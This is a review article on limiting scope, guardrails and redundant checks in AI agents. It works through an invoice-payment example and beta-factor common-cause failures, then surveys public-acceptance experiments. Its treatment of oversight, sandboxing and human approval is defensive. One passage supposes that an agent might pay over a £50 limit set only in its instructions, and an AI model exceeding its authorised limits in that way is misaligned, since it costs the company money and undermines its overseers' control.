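# Limited scope, guardrails and backup checks in automated AI systems: public acceptance and industry practice

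## What the three safeguards are and what counts as acceptance

Bounded scope, guardrails and redundant safeguards make an automated system safer without making it better at its job. Bounded scope is a limit that designers set in advance on the tasks a system may perform, the places it may operate, or the data, money or time it may use. For example, a robotaxi company may offer rides only within a set area. A guardrail is a rule or mechanism that blocks, pauses or alters an action while the system is running. A redundant safeguard is an additional check that can catch an error the first check misses, as when two radiologists read the same scan.

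These safeguards are older than AI. They matter again because companies now sell AI agents, which use software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, and anyone who deploys an agent has to decide how much it may do on its own. Designers who restrict a system usually hope for fewer or smaller accidents and a public more willing to accept it. Designers can largely predict the effect on accidents through engineering and arithmetic. Public willingness depends on what people know about the design, and on whether "acceptance" means a poll answer, regular use or a licence.

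### One agent and 1,000 invoices

An AI agent might pay a company's bills by reading each invoice, matching it to an order and sending the money. If 2% of 1,000 payments were wrong, because the amount was incorrect, the bill was a duplicate or the supplier did not exist, the agent would make 20 wrong payments. At £500 each, the expected loss would be £10,000. A guardrail could compare every payment with the purchase order and hold those that did not match. If it missed 10% of the errors, two wrong payments would go out and the expected loss would fall to £1,000.

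The company can reduce the remaining £1,000 expected loss by limiting the agent's scope. If no payment may exceed £50, the same two errors cost at most £100 in total. Redundancy can also reduce the expected loss to £100. If a second check also misses 10% of errors, and fails independently of the first, the two checks together miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the 20 wrong payments. That is an average of 0.2 payments at £500 each.

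The two designs give the same figure but have different weaknesses. A cap works even when nobody notices the error, but someone other than the agent must pay every invoice over £50, and the £100 doesn't include that person's mistakes. The second check lets the agent keep handling large invoices, but it helps only when it catches an error the first check missed, and it will also delay some correct payments. The worst cases differ too. The cap limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments, so 1,000 wrong payments of £50 would still lose £50,000, and a careful company would add a limit on the daily total.

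It also matters where the company enforces a limit. An agent may make a payment over £50 even if its written instructions forbid it, unless its bank refuses such transfers. In *Assured Autonomy*, a conceptual article from operations research, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) warn that "prompts are not enforceable constraints". They describe an agent's autonomy along six dimensions, including the range of actions open to it, its authority to make commitments, the arrangements for overriding it and the tightness of its guardrails. Under this scheme, a company can widen an agent's scope and tighten its guardrails at the same time. They argue that safe operation demands more structure of this kind as autonomy increases, which is a separate question from whether customers would notice or care.

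A sandbox is a stricter form of bounded scope that limits which files, networks and services a program can reach. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, finds that sandboxing makes agents much easier to oversee. An agent that cannot post to the internet or edit a computer's files cannot cause unexpected harm by doing so. The report adds that sandboxing does not suit every application, since some systems have to act directly in the world. For example, a sandboxed agent could prepare invoice payments for someone else to send, but an agent that sends them needs access to real money, and the company has to choose how much.

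### When two checks fail together

The £100 for the second check assumed that the checks were independent, but real invoice checks may well not be fully independent. Suppose a fraudster breaks into a supplier's email account and sends a convincing bill with new bank details, and a clerk updates the supplier file to match. Two programs that compare the bill with that file will both pass it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness defeats several safeguards at once.

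The nuclear industry led the work on this problem, and the most widely used of the resulting tools is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university teaching slides, define β as the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. For the invoice checks, let p be the rate at which one check misses errors. A share of those misses, βp, hits every check together. The rest, (1 − β)p, strikes each check separately. Two checks both miss an error if the shared cause occurs or if each happens to fail on its own, so their joint miss rate is approximately

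βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the first term is 0.02 and the second is 0.08 squared, or 0.0064. The two checks together miss about 2.6% of errors, whereas two independent checks would miss 1%. Adding a third check of the same kind changes only the second term, which becomes 0.08 cubed, or about 0.0005, so the miss rate falls to about 2.1%. No matter how many checks the company adds, the rate stays above βp, which is 2% here.

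| Share of misses in common (β) | Missed by two checks | Expected loss | Missed by three checks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | £100 | 0.1% | £10 |
| 0.05 | 1.4% | £140 | 0.6% | £59 |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | £264 | 2.1% | £205 |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | £525 | 5.0% | £501 |

The value of 0.2 is an illustration. For industrial safety equipment, Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 gives values of β between 0.5% and 10%, while Humphreys's 1987 checklist gives 30% for a system with the worst mark on every item. These figures are for hardware such as sensors and control logic, and Humphreys's rest on expert judgement. They are a poor guide to two language models reading the same invoice, which could have much more in common. The usual "coupling factors" listed in the slides, the properties that expose several components to one cause, include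 having the same design, software, procedures and operating staff. Two checkers built on one model would share most of these.

The model makes the crude assumption that a shared cause always defeats every check. A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reserves it for cases where data are scarce or a simple method is enough. The handbook also gives formulas in which a shared cause may defeat two components and spare a third. If only half of the shared misses reached all three invoice checks, the relevant formula would give a joint miss rate of about 1.2% instead of 2.1%. A third check is therefore useful mainly when it differs from the other two. A clerk who phones the supplier, using a number from an old contract, would probably add more than another program reading the same file. The standard defences against shared causes are to separate the checks and make them diverse, although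 Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity because it adds complexity and makes maintenance mistakes more likely.

The cap is less vulnerable to common causes of failure, because the bank refuses any transfer above £50 even when the checks fail. Combining the cap with two checks at β = 0.2 therefore leaves an expected loss of about £26. This holds only if the intruder who altered the supplier file cannot also raise the cap.

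### Who acts, who approves and who can interrupt

The second check could be a person. In a "human in the loop" arrangement, a person must approve or make a decision before it takes effect. This arrangement is one point on a scale of automation. Such scales go back to Sheridan and Verplank, who defined ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts that Parasuraman and colleagues later refined the idea, and that it entered regulation and industry practice through the SAE levels of driving automation.

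*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

| User's role | Who acts | What the user approves | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user, with the agent helping on request | Anything the agent suggests doing | Full control throughout |
| Collaborator | Both, on a common plan | The plan, which the user can edit directly | Take over the agent's work at any time |
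| Consultant | The agent, which asks for advice and preferences | Plans and revisions, by giving feedback | Pause the agent and request changes |
| Approver | The agent | Consequential actions and ways past a blocker | Refuse when the agent asks |
| Observer | The agent | Nothing | Emergency off-switch only |

They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which is smaller when an agent has few tools. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a great deal of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Bounded scope therefore mostly restricts agency, while approval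 rules restrict autonomy. The invoice agent could have a £50 cap and no supervision, or an unlimited account and a manager who approves every transfer. When people are asked whether they would accept "a more autonomous system", they might think of one with more agency or one with less supervision.

Bengio and colleagues consider human approval important in finance, healthcare and policing, where a wrong decision can do serious harm, but they also say it is often impractical. Sometimes decisions come too fast for anyone to review, as in a chat application with millions of users. People also bring their own errors and biases, which can compound the system's, and they tend to trust a machine's output more than its record warrants, which is known as automation bias.

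Automation bias takes two forms: people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on its advice when the advice is wrong. Researchers observed both in aviation and monitoring tasks before modern AI. In a randomised experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work and when they held more favourable views of AI. The people most comfortable with a system may therefore check it least, which is a problem for anyone who wants people both to accept the system and to supervise it.

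In the invoice example, the first check stops 18 wrong payments out of 1,000 and, if it raises no false alarms, passes 982, two of which are wrong. A manager who approves these one by one meets an error about once in 490 cases, and at two minutes each the job takes nearly 33 hours. The manager's attention would probably lapse. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at the approver level, along with getting an agent to recognise which actions are consequential enough to ask about. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several such scales, warns of over-reliance even at level 1, so the risk is not limited to highly autonomous agents.

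In beta-factor terms, automation bias raises β. A manager who approves everything the first check passes will miss every error that check missed, so β is 1 and the expected loss stays at £1,000, plus the manager's salary. Skills can also decay. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. Proposed remedies include making people more accountable for their decisions, giving them accurate expectations of what the system gets wrong, and running "reliance drills" that test whether staff notice errors. Bengio and colleagues caution that how well these measures work depends heavily on the task, the people and the setting.

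### Stated, behavioural and institutional acceptance

Stated acceptance is what people say in polls and survey experiments that they would allow or use. It is the easiest kind of acceptance to measure and the easiest to change. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe and found that results depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they sample and when they ask. Support also varies widely with the AI's task. The review adds that what people think about a technology differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. Yet the vast majority of the roughly 1,800 survey questions in the database it used, which covers 218 studies, concern what people think.

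Unlike a poll, two kinds of survey experiment can isolate the effect of a single design feature. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between systems whose features the researcher varies at random. For example, they might compare an invoice agent that has a £50 cap, no human approval and a 1% error rate with one that has no cap, a manager's approval and a 3% error rate, then choose again between agents with a new mix of features. Because the cap is assigned at random, agents with and without it are alike on average in everything else, so the difference in how often people choose them estimates the effect of the cap. In a vignette experiment, each respondent reads and rates a description of one situation, with details that vary at random from person to person. Comparing the average ratings of different versions gives the effect of each detail.

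Even with randomisation, a forced choice shows only which agent people prefer, and someone who wants neither may still pick the capped one. Respondents can also read more into a feature than the researcher intended, such as by taking a £50 cap as a sign that the maker expects trouble. Survey respondents don't have to wait for a manager to approve a payment, so the inconvenience of a safeguard probably matters less to them than it would at work.

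Behavioural acceptance is what people do when they can use, refuse or switch off a system. Researchers record whether participants rely on an AI's answer, hand a task over to it or change their own judgement after hearing its advice. Companies can count how many customers turn a feature on and how many later turn it off. Use counts as acceptance only when people are free to refuse, so an employee's use of the invoice agent doesn't count if the firm requires it.

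People's stated acceptance of AI can be higher or lower than their behaviour suggests. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between judging that a system deserves trust, trusting it and relying on it. In much of the research it reviews, people report trusting an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because they are anxious about new technology or see high risks in using it. Evidence of the opposite is newer and more limited. In one cross-cultural study, not yet peer-reviewed, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but shifted their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. A poll showing support for strict limits is therefore weak evidence that people will avoid a product without them.

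Institutional acceptance is permission or refusal by regulators, insurers, courts and professional bodies. The evidence for it is in permits and their conditions, insurance exclusions, judgments and clinical guidelines. It can differ from public opinion and from use because institutions answer to different people. A regulator has to consider bystanders who never chose the system, and an insurer has to consider rare large claims that ordinary users never think about. An authority can also approve a product that few people want, or rule on one long after people have adopted it. Institutions can also make a safeguard a condition of permission, so that a company adopts a cap or a second check whether or not its customers asked for one.

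None of the three kinds of acceptance measures safety. Everett and colleagues distinguish the characteristics that make a system worthy of trust from people's perception of those characteristics, and either can be present without the other. For example, findings are mixed on whether people place more trust in AI systems whose workings they can inspect, as designers of explainable AI had hoped. Better performance may not persuade people either. People strongly disapprove of autonomous weapons, largely because they regard them as less moral than soldiers, even though the weapons could in principle be more efficient.

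The invoice agent can fail in the same two ways. If the company adds a manager's approval and advertises it, but the manager approves everything, customers may well feel reassured even though the expected loss is still £1,000. If the company instead installs an independent second check without telling anyone, the expected loss falls to £100, but customers have no reason to think better of the agent.

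## Permit offices and hospitals: experiments that vary the design of an AI system

The best survey experiments on safeguards concern government offices and hospitals, where people can seldom choose which system makes decisions about them. These experiments most often vary human involvement, which serves as a guardrail if a person must approve each decision and as a backup check if a person can catch the machine's mistakes. They rarely vary limits on the tasks an AI may perform. Their results also seem to conflict on whether the public cares more about accuracy or human oversight.

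### Visas and parking permits

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 members of a UK online panel in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT. Respondents saw two imaginary systems for processing permit applications side by side and picked the one they preferred. Every system used an algorithm. The researchers varied six features at random:

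- the algorithm's share of the decision, which was 100%, 75%, 50% or 25%
- the algorithm's accuracy, which was 80%, 90% or 99%
- whether an applicant could appeal
- the cost of each application, from £10 to £1,000 for visas and from £10 to £100 for parking
- whether information about how the algorithm works was available
- who developed the algorithm (for visas), or whether the authority kept personal data and shared it with other departments (for parking)

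All respondents first made five choices about work visas issued by the Home Office, then five about residents' parking permits. For the parking permits, the researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group read that the council had little discretion and issued permits according to where people live. The other read that the council had a lot of discretion and issued permits according to need and caring responsibilities.

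The table gives the main results as average marginal component effects. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the chance that people chose a system when one feature changed, averaged over all combinations of the other features.

| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 90% instead of 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Accuracy of 99% instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
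| Human share of 25% instead of none | +1 | +1 | +4* |
| Human share of 50% instead of none | +3* | +1 | +1 |
| Human share of 75% instead of none | +4 | +3* | +1 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Cost of £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Cost of £1,000 instead of £10 | −20 | not offered | not offered |
| No information about the algorithm | −3 | −5 | −3 |

Asterisks mark estimates that are significant only at the 10% level, and the estimates of +1 are indistinguishable from zero. More human involvement helped in the visa task and, less certainly, in the parking task with little discretion. Even in those tasks, raising the human share from zero to three-quarters added only 3 or 4 points, while raising accuracy from 80% to 99% added 15 to 18.

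Human involvement seems to have made little difference to the parking choices. Two of the six estimates for it are statistically significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce 0.6 on average. There is thus only thin evidence that respondents preferred a human share of just 25% when officials had a lot of discretion. If they did, they might have worried about favouritism when an official judges who is needy enough for a parking permit.

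The wording may have made human involvement look less valuable than it is. In every option, including the fully algorithmic one, "an administrator processes the application", so respondents never saw a system without a person in it. The meaning of a 25% share of a decision is also unclear. The administrator might decide one case in four or contribute a quarter of the judgement in every case, and neither is the same as checking the algorithm's work.

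Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of a system's other faults. If respondents saw the administrator as someone who catches the algorithm's errors, the extra appeal of a 99% accurate algorithm over an 80% accurate one should have shrunk as the human share grew. At a human share of 75%, that extra appeal changed by −2, 0 and +4 points in the three tasks, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Respondents apparently did not think of the administrator as a backup. The clearest evidence of greater tolerance came from the parking task with little discretion, where a £100 price put people off by 7 points less when humans made most of the decision, perhaps because people accept that staff have to be paid.

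Respondents did value the right to appeal, which is a different kind of backup. Removing it lowered support for a system by 9 to 12 points, about three times the largest gain from human involvement. Because applicants have to start an appeal themselves, this safeguard misses permits that were wrongly granted. It might be popular because it protects the applicant and requires nothing until something goes wrong.

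The human share affected choices mainly among respondents who preferred dealing with a person to using an app. Before the choices, the researchers asked how likely respondents were to use an app for tasks such as reporting potholes or applying for a passport. Those who preferred a person chose 47% of the visa systems with no human share and 54% of those with a 75% share. Knowledge of AI, measured by a short quiz, made no significant difference.

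### Hospitals in Germany and Denmark

Accuracy also mattered most in a hospital experiment. Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, gave 3,030 people in Germany two short descriptions of a municipal hospital that uses AI to relieve its doctors, one about diagnosis and one about planning treatment. Their sample came from a panel recruited by random sampling, with extra people from immigrant families, rather than from volunteers who had joined a commercial panel. They collected the answers between December 2023 and February 2024.

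Respondents in this vignette experiment rated each hospital from 1 (fully in favour) to 7 (complete rejection), and the average rating for diagnosis was 4.3. The table shows how far each feature of the diagnostic AI moved the rating towards rejection.

| Feature of the AI | Compared with | Shift towards rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Decides independently and tells the patient | Doctors decide and tell the patient | 0.41 |
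| Wrong more often than doctors | Wrong as often as doctors | 0.78 |
| Wrong less often than doctors | Wrong as often as doctors | −0.70 |
| Doctors cannot trace its decisions, and nobody monitors it | Traceable and constantly monitored | 0.86 |
| Partly traceable and monitored from time to time | Traceable and constantly monitored | 0.18 |
| Doubles costs over ten years | Costs stay the same | 0.47 |
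| Halves costs over ten years | Costs stay the same | 0.07 (not significant) |

The results for treatment were very similar. Kühne and colleagues found that reliability explained up to 10.5% of the variation in people's answers, transparency up to 4%, cost up to 1.5% and autonomy up to 1.3%. All four features together never explained more than 16.8%, so people who read the same description still disagreed a great deal.

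Autonomy looks less important in these percentages than in the ratings because explained variance grows with the square of an effect. A feature that moves ratings twice as far explains roughly four times as much variance. Going from an AI that errs more often than doctors to one that errs less often moved the rating by 1.48 points, which is 3.6 times the effect of autonomy, but the error rate explained about eight times as much variance as autonomy did.

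The "transparency" feature also includes human oversight. People disliked its worst version, an AI that doctors cannot trace and nobody monitors, more than an AI that makes more mistakes than doctors. Traceability and monitoring always changed together, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.86 comes from monitoring. Occasional monitoring with partial traceability was almost as acceptable as constant monitoring with full traceability. A hospital could therefore keep most of the public support with much less supervision, even if that was too little to catch the errors.

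In a Danish experiment, people gave the most weight to human responsibility and little to accuracy. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment, in which 1,027 adults chose between AI systems for hospitals. Each person made 12 choices, each time picking one of three systems or "none of these". The researchers then estimated each feature's share of the total weight in people's choices.

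| Feature | Share of total weight |
|---|---|
| Whether the physician or the system is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| How well anyone can explain the decision | 27.3% |
| Whether the system has been tested for discrimination | 14.8% |
| Performance compared with a physician | 6.6% |
| Diagnosis or treatment planning | 3.0% |
| Severity of the diseases it handles | 1.5% |

The German results appear to support spending a hospital's limited budget on a better algorithm, while the Danish results appear to support spending it on the doctors who take responsibility.

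### Accuracy or oversight

Much of the conflict comes from the options the researchers offered. In the Danish study, a feature's weight depends on the gap between its most and least popular versions, which was 3.80 for responsibility and 0.59 for performance in the study's units. But the three versions of performance were "equally good" as a physician, "somewhat better" and "significantly better", so nobody had to consider an AI that was worse than their doctor. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including a worse AI would probably have raised the weight of performance. They left it out because they did not expect hospitals to introduce a system known to be worse than their staff.

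The German respondents did see a version of the AI that was wrong more often than doctors. A rough calculation from the study's coefficients suggests that without this version, reliability would have explained about 3.6% of the variation in support for AI diagnosis instead of 10.5%. That is slightly less than the transparency feature with its monitoring, and about three times as much as autonomy. Including this version therefore explains most of reliability's lead, but not why autonomy mattered so little in Germany.

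A later American study allows the same comparison within a single group of people. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth photographs the rash and an AI makes an initial diagnosis. Respondents chose between pairs of visits, which could vary in whether a clinician was present and whether the AI was worse than a general practitioner, as good as one, as good as a specialist or better than a specialist.

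Respondents were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit when the AI was better than a specialist than when it was worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence raised the likelihood by 18.4 points, so Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most. But 19.1 of the 32.5 points came from raising the AI to the level of a general practitioner. Improving it from there to better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence did. Performance therefore mattered more than a clinician's presence only when the comparison included an AI worse than a general practitioner.

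The next table does the same for all four studies. The units differ between rows, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Worst to best accuracy offered | The same without the worst option | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues, visas | 18 points (80% to 99%) | 10 points (90% to 99%) | 4 points (no human share to 75%) |
| Kühne and colleagues, diagnosis | 1.48 | 0.70 (as good as doctors to better) | 0.41 (doctors decide, not the AI) |
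| Bracic and colleagues | 32.5 points | 13.4 points (GP to better than a specialist) | 18.4 points (clinician present) |
| Ploug and colleagues | no option worse than a physician | 0.59 (as good as a physician to significantly better) | 3.80 (physician responsible, not the system) |

Removing the worst option reverses the order in the American study and leaves it unchanged in the UK and German ones. The remaining differences may come from how each study described the human's role. The Danish respondents compared a physician being responsible for the decision with a system being responsible for it. Because a computer cannot lose its licence or explain itself to a complaints board, many people may have read the second option as meaning that nobody would answer for a mistake. The German respondents compared doctors making the decisions with an AI making them, without being told who would be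 to blame, and the UK respondents saw only percentages.

If that reading is right, the large Danish result reflects a demand for accountability as much as a belief that doctors catch errors. A doctor who signs whatever the system recommends would satisfy that demand without preventing any mistakes. Clinician presence in the American study is also ambiguous. Bracic and colleagues treat it as a human in the loop, but respondents read only that a clinician would be there during the visit. They might have wanted the clinician to overrule the AI or only to talk with them about the rash.

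The medical studies fairly consistently find that people strongly resist an AI that is worse than the person it replaces, and no study suggests that a human presence fully makes up for it. Once the AI is as good as that person, people value human oversight more than further accuracy in the Danish and American studies, and in the German one if monitoring counts as oversight. These later findings are probably more relevant to most decisions about deployment, since a hospital is unlikely to buy a system it knows is worse than its staff. For permits, accuracy mattered most in every comparison, but a wrongly refused parking space does less harm than a missed tumour, and the experiment offered only a weak form of human oversight.

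Real patients and applicants also know much less about the system than these respondents did. Each experiment told respondents how accurate the system was, in a table or a sentence. As Bracic and colleagues note, patients rarely receive information about an AI's performance, training data or certification. They can usually see whether a doctor is in the room. A visible human might therefore influence people more in practice than in a survey, because they have nothing else to judge by.

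*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), a study registered in May 2026, should measure more directly how much accuracy people would trade for human oversight. The researchers planned to survey about 1,500 US adults on autonomous weapons and AI judges. Half would read about a system that acts with no human involvement in real time, and half about one in which a human authorises or can override each decision. The researchers would then offer each respondent larger and larger improvements over human decision-makers, from 1% to 100%, until the respondent accepted the AI or had refused every offer. If oversight substitutes for accuracy, people should accept a smaller improvement when a human can intervene. The plan also includes a task with real money, in which respondents can give up part of a bonus to change a donation to a group that opposes such systems. The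 registry entry describes the design but contains no results.

### Task limits and several checks

Human involvement is the only safeguard that all four experiments on permits and hospitals tried to vary. They offer much less evidence on limited scope. The Danish study varied whether the AI handled "only" less severe diseases or both mild and very severe ones. This received 1.5% of the weight, the least of the six features. On average, people slightly preferred the limited system. In the estimates by education, the least educated respondents preferred the limit and the most educated preferred the system without it.

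People may still care about bounded scope despite the Danish result. Every system in the study performed at least as well as a physician, so a patient had little to gain from excluding severe diseases from its scope and might miss out on a better diagnosis. A limit is most useful when a system may fail badly, as when a £50 cap stops an invoice agent from sending £5,000 to a fraudster. The Danish survey included no information about how much harm an error could do, with or without the limit.

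In the parking tasks, UK respondents were 7 or 8 percentage points more likely to choose a system that used personal data only for the decision than one that kept the data and shared it with other departments. This effect was at least twice as large as that of any level of human involvement in the parking task with little discretion. It shows that people will favour at least one kind of limit, though this one restricts what the government does with information rather than what the algorithm may decide.

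The American study's three certificates are the closest test of redundant safeguards after the right to appeal. The AI used in a visit might be approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, and certified by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group, and by the local hospital. FDA approval and Mayo Clinic certification each raised the chance of choosing a visit by 11.1 points. Local certification raised it by only 7.8, even though the local hospital's own tests are the ones that can show whether a system works on its patients and equipment.

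Adding these figures gives 30 points for a system with all three certificates. Adding them this way assumes that a third certificate persuades people as much as it would alone, but one from a respected organization may well be enough for most people. Bracic and colleagues state that they cannot evaluate such combinations with their design. Certificates are also issued for the whole system before the patient arrives, whereas a second radiologist can catch an error in a particular scan.

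Participants in the four experiments were not asked to compare one check on a decision with two, or told whether the checks were independent. The results therefore don't show whether the public values redundancy, or would recognise that a second check adds less protection if it shares the first one's weaknesses. A conjoint experiment on the invoice agent could test this by varying the payment cap, the number of checks and whether the checkers use the same model. It would also need to state the expected loss for each design, so that respondents did not have to guess it.

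### Trust in government and the sense of control

Choosing one system over another does not show how people feel about being subject to either of them. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a working paper, asked about this directly. They recruited 1,201 people in the UK and gave each of them three descriptions of government work, covering tax, welfare benefits and bail. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work. Others had AI handling routine tasks and emphasised the benefits. The remaining versions kept the benefits and added one of three warnings:

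- the state might come to depend on AI as its own staff lose their skills
- people might not be able to fully contest the AI's decisions
- people might not be able to see how the AI reached its decisions

The favourable description of AI raised trust in the government from 3.21 to 3.71 compared with the human version. It also increased people's sense of having lost control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, which a survey about trust alone would have missed. The same people who thought AI would help the government make quick and good decisions were thus more likely to feel that "anonymous forces" were making decisions about their lives.

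Adding a warning lowered trust below its level in the human version and raised the average score for loss of control from 4.14 to about 5.4. The warning about contesting decisions had nearly the same effect as the other two. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of the people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI. These effects are large for a few lines of text, especially since the readers had just learned about the benefits.

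The experiment by Wuttke and colleagues is better evidence about fears than about remedies, because it did not include a version in which the government fixes the problem, for example by guaranteeing an appeal to a human official. It also did not add similar warnings to the description of human officials, whose decisions can also be slow to challenge and hard to understand. Some of the drop in trust might therefore be a response to reading criticism of any kind. The permit experiment provides some of the missing evidence about remedies, since its participants clearly preferred systems with an appeal. Neither study let people adjust the system themselves, as participants in the forecasting experiments could.

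The results also suggest that narrowing an AI's role will not remove the unease completely. The favourable description limited the AI to routine tasks, yet people still reported less control than when officials did the work. The study cannot show whether the narrow role reduced the unease, because no version described a broader role with the same benefits.

People may also be willing to use a system they do not trust. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, using a conjoint experiment in the United States. They varied the attributes of AI systems in five areas: armed drones, general surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. They define a trust paradox as a willingness to use a technology that exceeds trust in it. They then ran another survey experiment to help explain why people use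 AI they do not trust.

The trust paradox is compatible with the American rash study, in which the features that made people more likely to choose a visit also increased their trust in its diagnosis, by similar relative amounts. The paradox concerns how much trust people have to begin with, while the study measured how much a safeguard changes it. A safeguard could raise both trust and use and still leave trust well below use, so a hospital should not assume that patients who accept its AI also trust it.

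### When people want no AI at all

In the UK and American conjoint studies, every option used AI and respondents had to pick one. The 18.4 points for a clinician's presence therefore show that people prefer AI with a clinician to AI without one, but do not measure how many people would agree to either.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. The survey covered decisions about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each of these, fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% said that nobody should use AI in the decision at all. The respondents were online volunteers, whom the researchers matched to the US population by quotas and weighting, so the figures are less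 reliable than those from a random sample of the same size would be.

Keeping a human in charge makes AI more acceptable, but not to a majority. In hiring, 34% would let AI assist without making the final decision, more than three times the share who would let it decide alone. For parole, the share who would let AI only assist was 26%. About half of the public opposed any use of AI in hiring, and a better safeguard may not matter to them. The poll did not assign the options at random or describe how accurate the AI would be, so it cannot show how many opponents would accept a system that was better than a human recruiter.

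People who use AI are among those opposed. In the same survey, 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. Among the daily users, 48% said they were worried about it. A job applicant who writes with a chatbot can correct its text or stop using it, but has no such control over an AI that reads the application for the employer. Of all respondents, 76% wanted employers at least to disclose that they use one.

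## Forecasting experiments: how much control people need before they use an algorithm

Forecasting experiments measure how much people value being able to correct a machine's output. Researchers offer people a statistical model, let some of them change its forecasts and pay everyone for accuracy. Participants earn less if they reject a model that forecasts better than they do, so their choices are evidence of behavioural acceptance, although only a few dollars are at stake.

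### Seeing a model make mistakes

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that it grows when people see an algorithm make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted the percentile at which real business students had performed among their classmates. Before the paid round, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, another saw a model's 15 forecasts and the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students.

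In the paid round, the model was off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. Still, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The result held in three more studies, including two in which participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers and made almost twice the model's error. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had not seen its forecasts, though in one of the four studies this difference could have been due to chance.

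People seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 in the control group and 2.5 among people who had seen only its forecasts. People's confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.7 in the control group and 2.5 among those who had seen only their own results, which was not a statistically significant difference. Unrealistic expectations may partly explain the harsher judgment. In the largest study, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked six correctly.

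The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the largest study, with 1,036 people, because some of their earlier experiments had produced weaker results. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, seeing it err reduced the share who chose it only slightly, from 63% to 55%.

People do not always start out averse to algorithms. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, a tendency they call algorithm appreciation. Telling people how accurate human and algorithmic forecasts are may also help after they have seen errors. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2025) reports that this information can eliminate the effects of feedback on which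 type of forecast they choose.

### Permission to change the forecasts

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether having some control over an algorithm's forecasts makes people more willing to use it. Participants predicted the maths-test percentiles of 20 real American high-school students from nine facts about each student. The researchers told them that a model built on data from thousands of students was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants then made a single choice, covering all 20 students, between their own forecasts and the model's. The researchers had randomly assigned them to groups that differed in what they could do with the model's forecasts.

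| Experiment | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model | Average change by those who chose it (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (288 people) | None | 32% | none |
| First | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% | 4.7 |
| First | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% | 5.3 |
| Second (816 people) | None | 47% | none |
| Second | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% | 5.0 |
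| Second | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% | 2.6 |
| Second | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% | 1.3 |

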